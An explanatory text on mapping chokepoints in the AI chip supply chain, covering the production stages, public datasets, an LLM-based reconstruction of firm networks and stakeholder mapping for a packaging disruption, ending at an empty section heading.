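# Mapping chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain to assess the security of AI hardware

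## What AI chips depend on and what security means for them

Chokepoint mapping is a method for finding where the supply of a product could fail, or where somebody could cut it off. Analysts list the stages of production and the firms that carry out each one. They then estimate how hard each firm would be to replace, and what would happen if it stopped delivering, refused to deliver, or delivered something that an adversary had altered. Governments have used the method on medicines, batteries and minerals. Much of the recent work concerns semiconductors, particularly the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

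Engineers call those chips AI accelerators. Each one combines processors and fast memory in a single package, and its thousands of computing cores work in parallel on the matrix multiplications that AI models perform repeatedly. The best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU) and Google's tensor processing unit. Accelerators are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

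Few firms can make AI chips, and some production steps have only one supplier. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rated the layers of the AI economy on a concentration index that reaches 10,000 when a market has a single supplier. Cloud computing scored 1,410, advanced chip packaging 8,100, and the machines that print the finest circuits 10,000.

### From specification to server

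Engineers designing an AI accelerator, such as those the American chip designer Nvidia sells to data centres, first specify how the chip should behave in the system that will hold it. They turn the specification into a schematic of connected components, turn the schematic into a physical layout of transistors and wires, and check that the layout will behave as intended. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) describes these steps in a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Engineers drew circuits by hand until the 1970s, but a modern chip has billions of transistors, so designers now depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software, which comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. They also license core IP, ready-made blocks of circuitry, from firms such as Arm.

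Nvidia sends the layout to a foundry, an outside plant that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, that is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The foundry builds the circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a film of material and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, the photomask, to transfer the circuit pattern to the photoresist. Etching tools carve the pattern into the film, other tools clean and flatten the surface, and the cycle repeats dozens of times. The process requires wafers, photomasks, photoresists, very pure gases and chemicals, and the machines themselves. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites an estimate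 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, that some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

Memory is supplied separately. An accelerator has to exchange data with its memory very quickly, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of several memory chips. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three large suppliers. Their plants also need wafers, chemicals and process machines, and they buy some of these from the same firms that supply the foundry.

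Packaging plants cut finished wafers into separate chips, called dies, and join the processor dies to the memory stacks in one unit. TSMC's process for this, CoWoS, sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer whose wiring carries signals between them. The main inputs are the interposer, the bonding equipment and the package substrate, a small and very precise circuit board that comes largely from Japanese firms such as Ibiden and Shinko Electric. Specialised machines then run the chip to find faults. These faults cost more than in a simple chip, because one bad die can spoil a package that already holds several good ones.

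Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the packages on boards and the boards in servers. The products sold at this stage can be very large. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia describes a liquid-cooled system that connects 72 of its Blackwell GPUs with 36 of its general-purpose processors. Such a system also needs network switches, optical links, power equipment and cooling, and the number of components makes this last stage the hardest part of the supply chain to trace. Khan and colleagues estimate that a single chip goes through more than 1,000 steps in all and crosses borders 70 or more times.

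### Chokepoints and bottlenecks

Losing a supplier would cause no lasting trouble at most of those thousand steps, but chokepoints are the exception. The online textbook chapter *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* gives a usable test for them: the input is essential to what depends on it, few firms or places produce it, buyers cannot easily substitute something else, and new capacity takes years to build. All four conditions must hold. Coffee and bananas fail the test even though Americans import nearly all of them, because other growers are ready to sell and armies don't depend on either.

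Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines pass the test. Chipmakers need them for the most advanced processes, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes them all. A foundry that lost access could use older machines, but it would have to give up the finest circuits or accept a much costlier process. China's chip subsidies offer partial evidence of how hard it would be to rebuild this capability elsewhere. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a companion to the CSET report, put those subsidies at $15 billion a year, and five years later Akimitsu still found that a single company made the machines that print leading-edge logic. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 8 percent of an early $12.7 billion tranche went to equipment and materials combined.

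An input's price is a poor guide to how much chip production depends on it. If a chemical accounts for one percent of what a chip costs to make, doubling its price raises that cost by only one percent, but losing the supply stops production. Akimitsu concludes more generally that the danger in a chokepoint lies in losing the input, and that a rise in its price matters little. A list of the most expensive inputs would therefore miss many of the chokepoints. Marciniak makes a similar point about cheap chemicals that must meet extreme purity standards and pass long qualification by each customer.

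A bottleneck, unlike a chokepoint, is the step whose capacity currently limits output. Marciniak describes data centres that have their GPUs but cannot use them because switches, optical modules, power equipment or cooling have not arrived. Several firms sell network switches, including Broadcom, Arista and Cisco, so a shortage of switches can hold up a whole cluster without giving any one supplier much power over the buyer. Ordering more and waiting some months usually ends the shortage. EUV lithography remains a chokepoint even in a year when ASML delivers every machine its customers ordered and lithography limits nobody's output. When one step is both a bottleneck and a chokepoint, a shortage and a strategic weakness look alike from outside, which is how analysts come to confuse them.

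The test also leaves open for whom an item is a chokepoint. Khan and colleagues used the word for items that advanced chip production requires and that only the United States and its allies make, so their chokepoints are weaknesses of China's. A type of machine with one American and two Japanese makers qualifies by that standard, although a buyer in Seoul with three competing suppliers would have little reason to worry. The relevant share of supply depends on the threat. It is the whole alliance's share for a Chinese buyer facing a joint embargo, and a single plant's share for a buyer worried about fires and earthquakes.

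### Four questions about security

People who speak of securing the supply of AI chips may have any of four questions in mind.

The most common security concern for AI chips is availability, meaning whether a country or company can obtain the chips it needs, in a crisis as well as in normal times. Integrity means that the chips do what their designers intended and nothing more. Someone with access to the design files or the production line could insert a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that leaks data or disables the chip on a signal, and ordinary testing may not reveal it. Confidentiality means that rivals and foreign intelligence services cannot copy a chip's layout or manufacturing process. Leverage is the ability to deny others chips or the means of making them, and assessing it involves establishing who has that ability and over whom.

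TSMC shows how far the answers can diverge for a single supplier, even if the person asking sits in Washington throughout.

The availability of advanced AI chips is vulnerable to disruptions abroad. Khan warned in 2021 that American designers such as Nvidia and AMD would lose all ability to produce their most advanced chips if a crisis cut them off from foreign foundries. TSMC has since promised to build more capacity in the United States, which the Department of Commerce now puts at $265 billion of investment and 12 advanced chipmaking and packaging facilities. Those plants will help as they open, but they will still need machines, wafers and memory from abroad.

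The new plants do less for integrity. Khan counted outsourced fabrication as a risk because a foreign government might arrange for a backdoor, and making chips in the United States reduces that risk. But a foundry is only one of several parties that handle a chip. The industry association SEMI also lists mask shops, packaging and test houses, distributors and shippers, and warns that no single company can see the whole chain. Even if TSMC's Arizona factory were completely secure, its customers would still have to ask what happened to the chip before and after fabrication.

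The confidentiality of chip designs has little to do with whether chips arrive. A foundry needs a customer's layout to make its chips, so a foundry that serves most of the leading designers holds most of the leading designs. A thief could copy one of them without delaying production, and the designer might keep receiving flawless chips on schedule for years without learning of the theft.

The United States has strong leverage over TSMC, whose factories rely on American equipment and whose customers design chips with American software. Khan had listed controls on chips made abroad with such tools as an option for Washington, and in October 2022 the US government adopted controls that covered chips made outside the United States. Washington can therefore stop TSMC from selling certain chips to Chinese customers, but it could not keep TSMC's Taiwanese factories running through a blockade. Other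 governments also have power over production. Taiwan's government has authority over the company, and the Dutch government can withhold lithography machines. China, which claims Taiwan, could interrupt production by military force but has no comparable legal means.

The goals are in some tension, even within Khan's own brief. He wanted China to keep depending on chips from the United States and its allies, and he wanted the United States to depend less on overseas factories. Both are possible if new capacity is built only in friendly countries. If capacity spread more widely, everyone's supply would be safer, but the United States and its allies would lose the ability to withhold chips.

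### Where the method came from

*Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) supplied the idea that connects supply chains to state power. Farrell and Newman observed that global networks of money and information tend to develop hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections and a central intermediary is efficient. Eventually, avoiding the hub becomes impractical. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect, and can limit or penalise others' use of it, which they called the chokepoint effect.

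To exploit a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. The outcomes of the article's two cases depended on this. Banks around the world rely on SWIFT, a Belgian-based cooperative, for financial messaging. The United States and its allies could use it both to gather information and to cut countries off, so long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could gather information by itself, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of another state.

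Semiconductors played almost no part in Farrell and Newman's 2019 argument. In a footnote, they mentioned that something similar seemed to be happening in supply chains, citing a news story about the Chinese telecoms company Huawei as an example. They expressly excluded commodity markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Later writers extended the argument from bank messages to lithography machines. This is reasonable, since ASML is as hard to avoid as SWIFT, but the evidence in the 2019 article does not by itself support it.

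Farrell and Newman were also arguing against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence had shaped the field. Keohane and Nye held that networks have several hubs, that dependence runs in both directions, and that unequal positions even out as others fill the gaps. The chip industry offers some support for each view. ASML needs TSMC's orders, which is the kind of mutual dependence Keohane and Nye had in mind. But Farrell and Newman claimed only that hubs resist change over the short to medium term, and if replacing a hub takes a decade, a government has time to exploit it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, later defined the phenomenon in terms of any "actor" with a favourable position in a network, which can include companies as well as states.

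In February 2021, when car factories were short of parts and hospitals were short of supplies, President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14017* (2021). It gave the Commerce Department 100 days to report on risks in chip manufacturing and advanced packaging, while other departments covered batteries, critical minerals and medicines. The order told officials to look for single points of failure, inputs with only one or two suppliers, and dominant supply from unfriendly or unstable countries, and to identify where key plants were and what substitutes were available. Later chokepoint studies use much the same list.

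The Biden administration released its 100-day supply chain report on June 8, 2021. A summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *Biden Administration Issues 100-Day Supply Chain Report* (2021), lists eight risks from the semiconductor chapter, including fragile supply, malicious disruption, and theft of intellectual property. The chapter recommended at least $50 billion in public funding for domestic chipmaking and research, as well as export controls on critical chipmaking equipment. Officials were thus already using the same assessment to protect domestic supply and restrict that of other countries.

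CSET had published its report a month before Biden signed the order. Khan and colleagues divided the industry into seven sectors, from research to distribution, split these into dozens of kinds of machine, material and chip, and graded American and Chinese capabilities in each. Their work later became the basis of a public dataset. The report is still a clear account of how chips are made, but its figures date from about 2019, so it is a poor guide to who makes them now. It also assigns each firm's output to the country of its headquarters, which Khan and colleagues acknowledged may not fully capture a country's real position. The main table leaves out most of the materials used in fabrication and packaging because data were lacking.

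Packaging shows how quickly a map of chokepoints can go out of date. In 2021 Khan and colleagues described assembly, testing and packaging as labour-intensive work with the lowest barriers to entry in the supply chain, and counted it among China's strengths. That was a fair description of ordinary packaging, which puts chips in plastic cases. AI accelerators need a different kind, and by 2026 a single firm was doing close to ninety percent of it.

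## Recording the stages, suppliers and links

A chokepoint map begins as a set of tables. An analyst decides which stages of production to cover and what each row will represent, lists the inputs, records which inputs go into which others, and then enters the suppliers and their market shares. Every share needs a date because shares change, as they have in packaging since 2021. The work is mostly clerical, but the choice of stages and rows determines what the finished map can show.

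A country's recorded market share depends on how narrowly the analyst defines each product. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, comes in several grades. Japan controls over 70 percent of the photoresist market and 95 percent of the market for high-end EUV resists, according to figures that TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, took from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. Recording photoresist as one product would show Japan as the leader with some competition, and would hide that it has close to a monopoly on the EUV resist that the most advanced processors require. But if the analyst keeps dividing products into narrower categories, the list soon becomes too long to act on. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the same trade-off for AI as a whole, where a broad definition of the supply chain dilutes priorities and a narrow one misses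 risks.

The next choice is whether to record countries, firms or plants. Customs statistics count goods as they cross a border, so a map that relies on them has countries as its rows. EconPol's *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* does this. In its data, nine countries dominate trade in materials and equipment, and the leading exporter varies across 75 types of chip. Such a map does not show which firm a shipment came from. A map of firms may show a company with plants in four countries as a single row. Some commercial databases list individual plants, including one of assembly and test sites that SEMI publishes with the research firm TechSearch International.

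### One input in five tables

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) turned CSET's 2021 report into a free public dataset, with the input as its basic unit. ETO's *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset* covers advanced logic chips only, so anyone mapping an AI accelerator has to add the high-bandwidth memory separately. It consists of five linked tables. Filled in for photoresist, they look roughly like this:

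| Table | What it records | Photoresist |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | The broad phases of production | Fabrication |
| Inputs | Each process, tool and material, with a short description | Photoresist, a material |
| Sequence | Which input goes into another, or is a subtype of it | Photoresist goes into photolithography |
| Providers | Countries and firms, with each firm's home country | Japan; Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan); JSR (Japan) |
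| Provision | Which provider supplies which input, and its market share | Japan supplies photoresist, with its share; Tokyo Ohka Kogyo supplies photoresist |

The sequence table links the entries into a map. It records, for example, that photoresist is an input to photolithography and that photolithography is part of fabrication, so a user can follow the entries forward to see what would stop if photoresist ran out. The table can also mark one input as a subtype of another, as ETO does in listing EUV machines under lithography equipment. Subtypes address the boundary problem only if someone has found a separate market share for the relevant subtype.

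Each row of the provision table pairs one provider with one input. In the first release, in October 2022, the table usually gave market shares by country, combining the shares of all firms headquartered in each. Some shares were blank, which might mean that they were unknown or tiny, so ETO added a flag for negligible providers. Where a firm's own share is missing, the flag applies if its home country has 2 percent or less of the world market. This works well enough for finding dominant suppliers but is less helpful for finding replacements, since the best candidate might be a small producer in a country with no others.

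An analyst could extend the tables further upstream, to the resins and solvents in photoresist and their makers. Each extra tier requires the same research with worse data, because few market analysts cover small chemical companies. ETO stopped well short of that, so a firm that sells to a photoresist maker can be a single point of failure for the whole industry without appearing in the five tables. ETO describes its data as high-level, intended to orient non-specialists, and advises against using them to choose or vet suppliers.

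The first release also went out of date quickly. Nearly all its figures came from the CSET report and dated from about 2019, although ETO's researchers updated some company names and countries in 2022. ETO replaced most of the figures in July 2025. The documentation for ETO's *Supply Chain Explorer*, the web tool that displays the dataset, lists the changes: company-level shares, 2024 figures in place of most of the 2019 ones, a revised list of inputs, and new country affiliations. The company shares matter most for chokepoints, because a 90 percent national share could belong to one firm or to five competitors, and a buyer's position is quite different in the two cases.

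Some inputs still have figures from 2019 or 2022. The main source for the new release is an equipment database from the research company TechInsights, which is unlikely to cover chemicals, so anyone looking up a material should check the year first. The categories were also revised, so a change in share between releases may reflect a new definition as well as a change in the market. ETO's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* compares 2019 with 2024 to report gains by Chinese toolmakers, but the tool itself holds no historical data.

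It is harder to judge how a vendor arrived at a number than how old the number is. ETO has said that some of the market research behind its first release came from companies that do not fully disclose their methods, and that it considered them credible but could not check them in detail. Photoresist figures illustrate the problem. Commercial Times credited two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, with about 80 percent of the global market, but gave Japan's share as "over 70 percent". Both figures can be right only if Japan's share is above 80 percent or if they describe different products. For EUV resist, Digital Today, a Korean news site, cites the research firm QYResearch for a share of about 90 percent among three Japanese companies, compared with 95 percent for Japan as a whole. The difference could come from other Japanese producers, since Mizuho Bank also lists Sumitomo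 Chemical and Fujifilm as makers of photoresist, but it could equally come from different methods, and an outsider has no way to tell which.

### Asking why nobody else supplies it

Market shares show who supplies an input today, but not why nobody else does or whether somebody could. Kleinhans (2022), in *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #2*, a policy brief for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, proposed a grid for collecting that information. One side of the grid has three levels: inputs, production steps (design, fabrication, and assembly and test), and types of finished chip. For each item, the analyst works through three sets of questions.

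Market questions cover how many companies and countries supply the item, how large the market is and how fast it is growing, and whether buyers want a standard or customised product. Questions about barriers to entry cover capital costs, economies of scale, specialist knowledge, patents and licences, certification, and the difficulty customers face in switching suppliers. Technology questions cover what the item does, how it is likely to develop, whether other industries use it, and whether it has military value or could compromise the finished chip.

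Kleinhans put finished chips on the grid because supply chains differ so much between types of chip. Memory chips are a commodity that depends on scale and silicon wafers, while some radio chips for 5G networks need gallium nitride and specialised expertise. Mapping semiconductors as one industry hides those differences. Kleinhans counted about 50 types of manufacturing equipment and up to 400 chemicals at the input level alone, so the brief advised governments to start with a single item, such as EUV photoresist.

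The grid is a questionnaire with no rule for combining the answers, so two ministries could fill it in identically and still disagree about whether the item is a chokepoint. It is useful because it makes them record the obstacles to replacement, which ETO's tables have no column for. A buyer of EUV resist who knew only that Japanese firms hold 95 percent of the market could not tell whether a Korean or American newcomer would need one year or ten to offer a replacement.

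Kleinhans wanted a permanent government unit to do this work, starting from commercial datasets and updating the results every six months. Positions and chokepoints, Kleinhans argued, would not change significantly in less time, and industry should handle the day-to-day monitoring of shortages. Six months seems frequent enough for market shares; ETO's dataset, by comparison, went almost three years between releases. But links between individual firms change much faster. Research on tax records, which show almost every sale between businesses in a country, has found that around 55 percent of supply links change from one year to the next.

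### Counting by plant

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has taken on a role close to the continuing one Kleinhans had in mind, though for a group of countries. Its *Mapping the semiconductor value chain*, published in June 2025, divides the industry into segments, identifies the actors, inputs and available datasets, and traces the links between economies. The OECD found that critical inputs are highly concentrated in particular regions, economies specialise in certain segments, and trade dependencies are growing. It advised governments to diversify supply and share information about markets and policies.

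The list of datasets matters because the OECD's next paper, *The chip landscape*, found that the available datasets contradict one another. The paper maps fabrication plants, or fabs, using two commercial sources, SEMI and TechInsights, which OECD staff corrected and supplemented with company reports and interviews. The sources disagree even about firms as large as Samsung. Samsung's foundry business advertises eleven generations of logic process, labelled from 3 to 180 nanometres. SEMI's database lists five Samsung processes as in production, but two of them, 9 and 11 nanometres, are not on Samsung's own list. TechInsights lists eight, including four that Samsung doesn't list.

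SEMI usually lists one process size for each fab, often the finest the fab can manage, while TechInsights lists a range with rough shares of capacity. The same plant can appear as a 40-nanometre fab in one database and as a fab for 40, 65, 90 and 130 nanometres in the other. An analyst who relies on the single number will credit the plant's whole output to its finest process and overestimate advanced capacity. This error is dangerous when mapping chokepoints because the analyst will count alternative suppliers that don't exist.

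Process size is also a poor guide to what a plant can make. The OECD gives the example of a firm looking for a second manufacturer for a power-management chip that uses a 40-nanometre process with a particular mix of transistors. Another foundry's 40-nanometre line will be of little use if it was designed for radio chips. Neither vendor consistently records these variants. AI accelerators have a related problem at the packaging stage, because a designer who has built a chip around one foundry's fabrication and packaging processes cannot move either one alone. The OECD concludes that comparing wafer capacity is becoming an inadequate way to judge whether one supplier could replace another.

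Entries for Chinese plants are the least certain. Their owners have little reason to publicise capacity while foreign governments worry about a glut of older chips, and the OECD thinks actual Chinese capacity is probably higher than its own estimate. For planned plants, the data can instead overstate capacity. The 2023 data rated an ams-OSRAM expansion in Malaysia as highly likely to operate, but by late 2024 the company had scaled it back and the database no longer listed it as likely to open soon. Intel's fab in Magdeburg and Samsung's in Pyeongtaek followed similar patterns.

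TechInsights supplies data to both the OECD and ETO, though from different products, so agreement between the two organisations on a figure may be less reassuring than it looks.

### Headquarters and territory

Like the CSET report, ETO counts output by headquarters, using that of a firm's ultimate parent company. A French company that manufactured everything in Asia would count as French. The resulting headquarters share can differ widely from the territorial share for the same input, which counts production where it takes place. TrendForce's *Japan Ramps Up Photoresist Investment for 2nm Chips* (2025) reports that the Japanese firm Tokyo Ohka Kogyo plans to spend 20 billion yen on a photoresist plant in South Korea. The plant's output will raise South Korea's territorial share without lowering Japan's headquarters share.

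Each count suits a different threat. A government needs the territorial share to judge what an earthquake or a blockade would stop. The headquarters share is more useful for judging which government could press a company to refuse a customer. Someone who used ETO's figures to judge the danger from an earthquake in Japan would include the output of Japanese companies' plants in Korea, which the earthquake would not damage.

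Researchers at Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy have built a framework that divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, including materials, chip design, packaging, data centres and public subsidy. An element, such as helium, is one distinct input, capability, service or condition that somebody needs to develop, build or operate AI systems. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts a country as having a "position" in an element if a firm with headquarters there supplies it, or if anyone produces or provides it on the country's territory. A country can have only one position in each element, even if it meets both conditions or has ten suppliers.

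Firms headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, while Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese firms are linked to only one position, but four activities take place in Vietnam, including contract assembly and testing of chips. A map of headquarters alone would hardly show Vietnam, although a flood or power failure there could interrupt the work of foreign chip companies. Switzerland would look almost irrelevant if only territory were mapped, although Swiss managers make decisions about production elsewhere. Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection establishes government control. A Vietnamese official can inspect or close a foreign-owned plant, but cannot order its parent company to keep sending materials.

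Alto Adige's *Esperti, 'nessun Paese può ottenere la sovranità esclusiva sull'IA'*, an Italian news report on the study, puts 101 Japanese firms in 69 of the 137 elements, which places Japan second to the United States and ahead of China. Counting positions shows the breadth of a country's involvement, but a position counts the same whether the firm has 95 percent of the world market or 1 percent. A country with only one position could have more power over the chain than a country with forty, so an analyst still has to look up market shares to find chokepoints.

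The choice between the two ways of counting also affects the best-known chokepoint. ASML assembles its most advanced lithography machines in the Netherlands, with optics from the German company Carl Zeiss and light-source components from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary incorporated in the United States. ETO's rule would count Cymer as Dutch, like its parent, so the record would not show the American part of the machine. *La soberanía en materia de IA es una ilusión*, an opinion article in El Financiero by the creators of the Cambridge framework, argues that the three countries hold this chokepoint jointly and that none of them can exploit it alone. The second claim goes too far. If each country contributes a part that ASML cannot replace, any one of them could stop production by withholding it, though none could guarantee production alone.

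The Cambridge group then checked its list of 137 elements against 117 policy and regulatory documents from 43 countries and territories, the European Union and the OECD. A third of the elements appear in none of the documents. Roughly a third of all references concern four elements: public investment, standards and governance bodies, rules on hosting data, and national or specialised datasets. Britain takes part in 41 elements, but its AI policies name three, according to Infobae's *Un estudio revela que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026). Those policies omit chip design and industrial gases, both British specialities.

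The comparison shows that the people who write AI policy mostly describe the end of the chain, such as models, data and investment, and seldom the materials and packaging that come before. It doesn't show that the missing third is invisible to governments, as news coverage described it, because the documents are about AI. A trade ministry may know a good deal about an industrial gas that the national AI strategy never mentions, and the Dutch government can withhold lithography machines whatever its AI strategy contains.

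### Reading links from company websites

All these maps were compiled largely by hand, so they contain the suppliers that somebody thought to look for. In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) tried to derive the links from what companies publish about themselves.

The researchers began with ORBIS, a commercial database of more than 460 million companies. To find the chip firms in it, they looked up companies that already appeared in ETO's dataset and in an industry directory, and noted the industry codes that came up repeatedly. More than 800,000 companies had one of those codes. They kept those whose description contained "semiconductor", "wafer", "lithography", "integrated circuit" or "photomask". That left 21,245 companies, of which 8,538 had their own website.

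Next they collected archived copies of the sites from Common Crawl, a public web archive, using two snapshots a year from 2015 to 2025, for a total of 170 million pages. They kept pages that linked to another firm in the pool and dropped sites that appeared only sporadically. That left about 200,000 pages, which they gave to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model. For each page, the model received the text and the two firms' web addresses and returned a single digit indicating whether one firm supplied the other, they were partners, one owned the other, or the text was too unclear to tell. Processing all the pages cost about $130. The result was a network of over 1,300 firms, with a new version for each year.

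To test the model, human annotators labelled 100 pages. The model reported a relationship on 43 of them and was right on 38, a precision of 0.884. It missed 16 of the 54 pages that had a real relationship, a recall of 0.704. Some misses were by design, because the researchers instructed the model to report nothing when the text was ambiguous. With so few pages, the true recall could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. It may well be lower, since the researchers balanced the sample so that pages without an identified relationship did not dominate it.

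Even a perfect score on this test would give little information about how much of the real network the method recovers, because the test covers only pages that reached the model, and most supply relationships never appear on a web page. Köse and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their network with the tax-record studies, in which the average firm has between 30 and 50 links. Theirs has 3,407 links among 999 firms, or about three and a half suppliers each. The comparison is a little unfair because tax records also include suppliers such as caterers and landlords, but the gap is still very large. A newer model would probably misread fewer pages, but it still could not find relationships that neither firm has made public.

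A comparison with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database that financial analysts use, also shows the gap. The two sources had 493 firms in common. Among those firms, S&P listed 3,031 supply links and the web network listed 1,692, but only 380 links appeared in both. Chance would have produced about 165, so the two sources clearly cover the same industry. Köse and colleagues emphasise the 78 percent of their links that S&P lacks, which they regard as new information. Some of those links will be errors. If the model's false-alarm rate on pages carried over to links, about 200 of the 1,692 would be wrong, most of them among the links missing from S&P.

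The small overlap also implies that both sources omit many links. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method here (3,031 times 1,692, divided by 380) suggests about 13,500 links among the 493 firms, of which the two sources together list about 4,300. The estimate is crude. False links and the longer period that S&P covers push it up, while the tendency of both sources to include the same prominent relationships pushes it down. But the error would have to be very large for either list to be close to complete.

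When a method for finding hidden suppliers has high precision and low recall, the links it records are usually real, but a missing link is almost no evidence that two firms don't trade. The search for chokepoints relies on missing links, because a firm counts as a sole supplier only if its customers have no link to another supplier of the same input. If the method overlooks a second supplier, the analyst will report a chokepoint that does not exist. If it overlooks the sole supplier itself, the analyst will not report the chokepoint, and nobody will notice the error.

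Because of a technical fault, Common Crawl contained no pages from TSMC, so the most important foundry in the world was missing from the initial data. Köse and colleagues noticed the gap because everyone in the field knows TSMC, and they collected its press releases separately. No one would have noticed if an obscure maker of purified chemicals had been missing. Even if its pages had been included, such a firm might have failed the keyword test if its description mentioned resins or gases but never wafers or semiconductors.

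The network is better at tracking firms that are already prominent. Köse and colleagues measured how often each company lies on the shortest path between two others, a common indicator of a bottleneck. Nvidia's score rose sharply from 2022 and TSMC's from 2020, while those of Intel and Arm fell. These results match what the industry knows about the AI boom, which supports the method but gives analysts no new information. Changes in the links over time are harder to interpret, because some firms may have ended a relationship while others merely stopped advertising it. The number of links fell by 9 percent during the chip shortage of 2022, and links between Chinese and American firms collapsed in 2024 and 2025, which the researchers attribute to trade restrictions.

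Companies disclose selectively even where the law requires some disclosure. A Stanford team is mapping AI supply chains from securities filings and press releases, and *AI Supply Chains*, a talk about the project, reports that organisations disclose different information about the same relationship in different places. Confidentiality clauses hide much of the rest. A small firm three tiers down that sells one chemical to one customer under such a clause leaves almost no public trace, so analysts have to find it by asking people in the industry, through surveys and workshops.

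## Mapping the people and organisations involved

To learn about a supplier that no database lists, analysts first have to work out whom in the industry to ask. They usually do this by stakeholder mapping, which means listing everyone who supplies, buys, regulates or knows about a step in production, and noting what each party wants and can do. For a chokepoint, the list should lead to people with information that public data lack, such as how many weeks of stock a buyer holds, and show who could relieve or exploit the chokepoint. The people with the information are often not the people with the power to act. For example, a sales manager at a small chemical distributor may know exactly who depends on whom but be unable to change it, while a minister who can block an export licence may not know what the chemical is for.

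### Power, interest and urgency

The most common tool is a grid that sorts parties by how much power they have over an outcome and how much they care about it. A guide to management tools from the University of Birmingham recommends engaging closely with parties that have both power and interest, keeping powerful but indifferent ones satisfied, keeping interested but weak ones informed, and spending little effort on the rest.

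The guide credits the grid to A. L. Mendelow, but Mendelow's axes were different. In *Environmental Scanning*, Mendelow (1981) used each stakeholder's power and how fast conditions were changing to determine how an organisation should monitor its surroundings. Chip analysts could use the second axis to decide how often to check on each stakeholder. ASML's hold on EUV lithography changes slowly, but a packaging firm's order book can change within a quarter.

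In 1997 Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed three attributes that make managers pay attention to a stakeholder. Power is the ability to achieve an intended result, legitimacy means that others regard the party's claim as proper, and urgency means that the claim is critical and cannot wait. Combining them gives seven types of stakeholder, and a party with all three should get the most attention. They called a party with power and urgency but no legitimacy "dangerous", which would fit a state threatening a blockade. A party with an urgent and legitimate claim but no power is "dependent", like people who live beside a leaking chemical plant and need somebody powerful to take up their case.

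Legitimacy is a difficult criterion to apply to stakeholders in export controls, since officials in Washington and Beijing disagree about whose claims are proper. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) drops it from a stakeholder analysis of AI supply chains because the chains are too new to have settled norms. The paper also groups chip manufacturers, data centres and cloud services as "infrastructure providers". That grouping suits its focus on who is accountable for harm to users, but a chokepoint analysis has to separate TSMC from the cloud companies that wait for its chips.

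None of these schemes records what each party knows, so chokepoint work needs a separate column for that. An analyst who followed the grid would spend the least effort on parties with little power and little interest, who may well include the people best able to name an obscure supplier.

### Six parties to advanced packaging

Suppose a European ministry wants to prepare for an earthquake that closes TSMC's advanced packaging lines in Taiwan for six months. It might start with a table like this one, whose ratings are rough judgements.

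| Party | What it knows | What it could do within six months | Power to restore supply | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packager (TSMC) | Capacity at each site, repair times, order of customers in the queue | Share out remaining capacity, send work to other sites or firms | High | High |
| Chip designer (Nvidia) | Which products it would drop, how long a redesign for another packager would take | Pay for capacity elsewhere, choose which buyers to serve first | High | High |
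| Memory makers (SK hynix, Samsung, Micron) | Stocks of high-bandwidth memory, delivery schedules | Store finished stacks | Low, except for Samsung, which also packages chips | High |
| Cloud buyers | Servers in stock, demand they could postpone | Delay orders, ration computing among customers | Low | High |
| Host government (Taiwan) | Condition of power, water and roads around the plants | Give the plants first call on electricity and repair crews | High | High |
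| Customer governments | Needs of their own armed forces and hospitals | Offer money, agree priorities with one another | Low | High |

The ministry would learn most from TSMC and Nvidia, which know how long it takes to move a design to another packager, but both have commercial reasons not to share this. Cloud companies with European customers would be easier to approach, and could at least say how long the chips already in Europe would last.

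Participants' positions in the table depend on the threat. If the danger is that a government cuts off certain buyers, the US government moves from low power to high, because TSMC depends on American equipment and software. Memory makers also gain power, because they could withhold their memory even though they cannot repair a packaging line. *Mutual dependency grid for stakeholder mapping* (Pan, Tang and Gulliver, 2013) proposes sorting supply chain participants by how much they depend on one another. This suits the case better than sorting by general power and interest, because a memory maker that refused to deliver would also lose sales.

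Every party in the table has a high interest, so the ministry should suspect that the table is incomplete. Ackermann (2024) advises managers to separate those who care about a strategy from those who do not but could still affect it, and a list drawn up from memory tends to omit the second group. One candidate for that group is Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that also makes the insulating film in most high-end package substrates. It has great power over AI accelerators, but an analyst listing firms in the AI industry would be unlikely to think of it.

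### Eighteen experts in Germany's orbit

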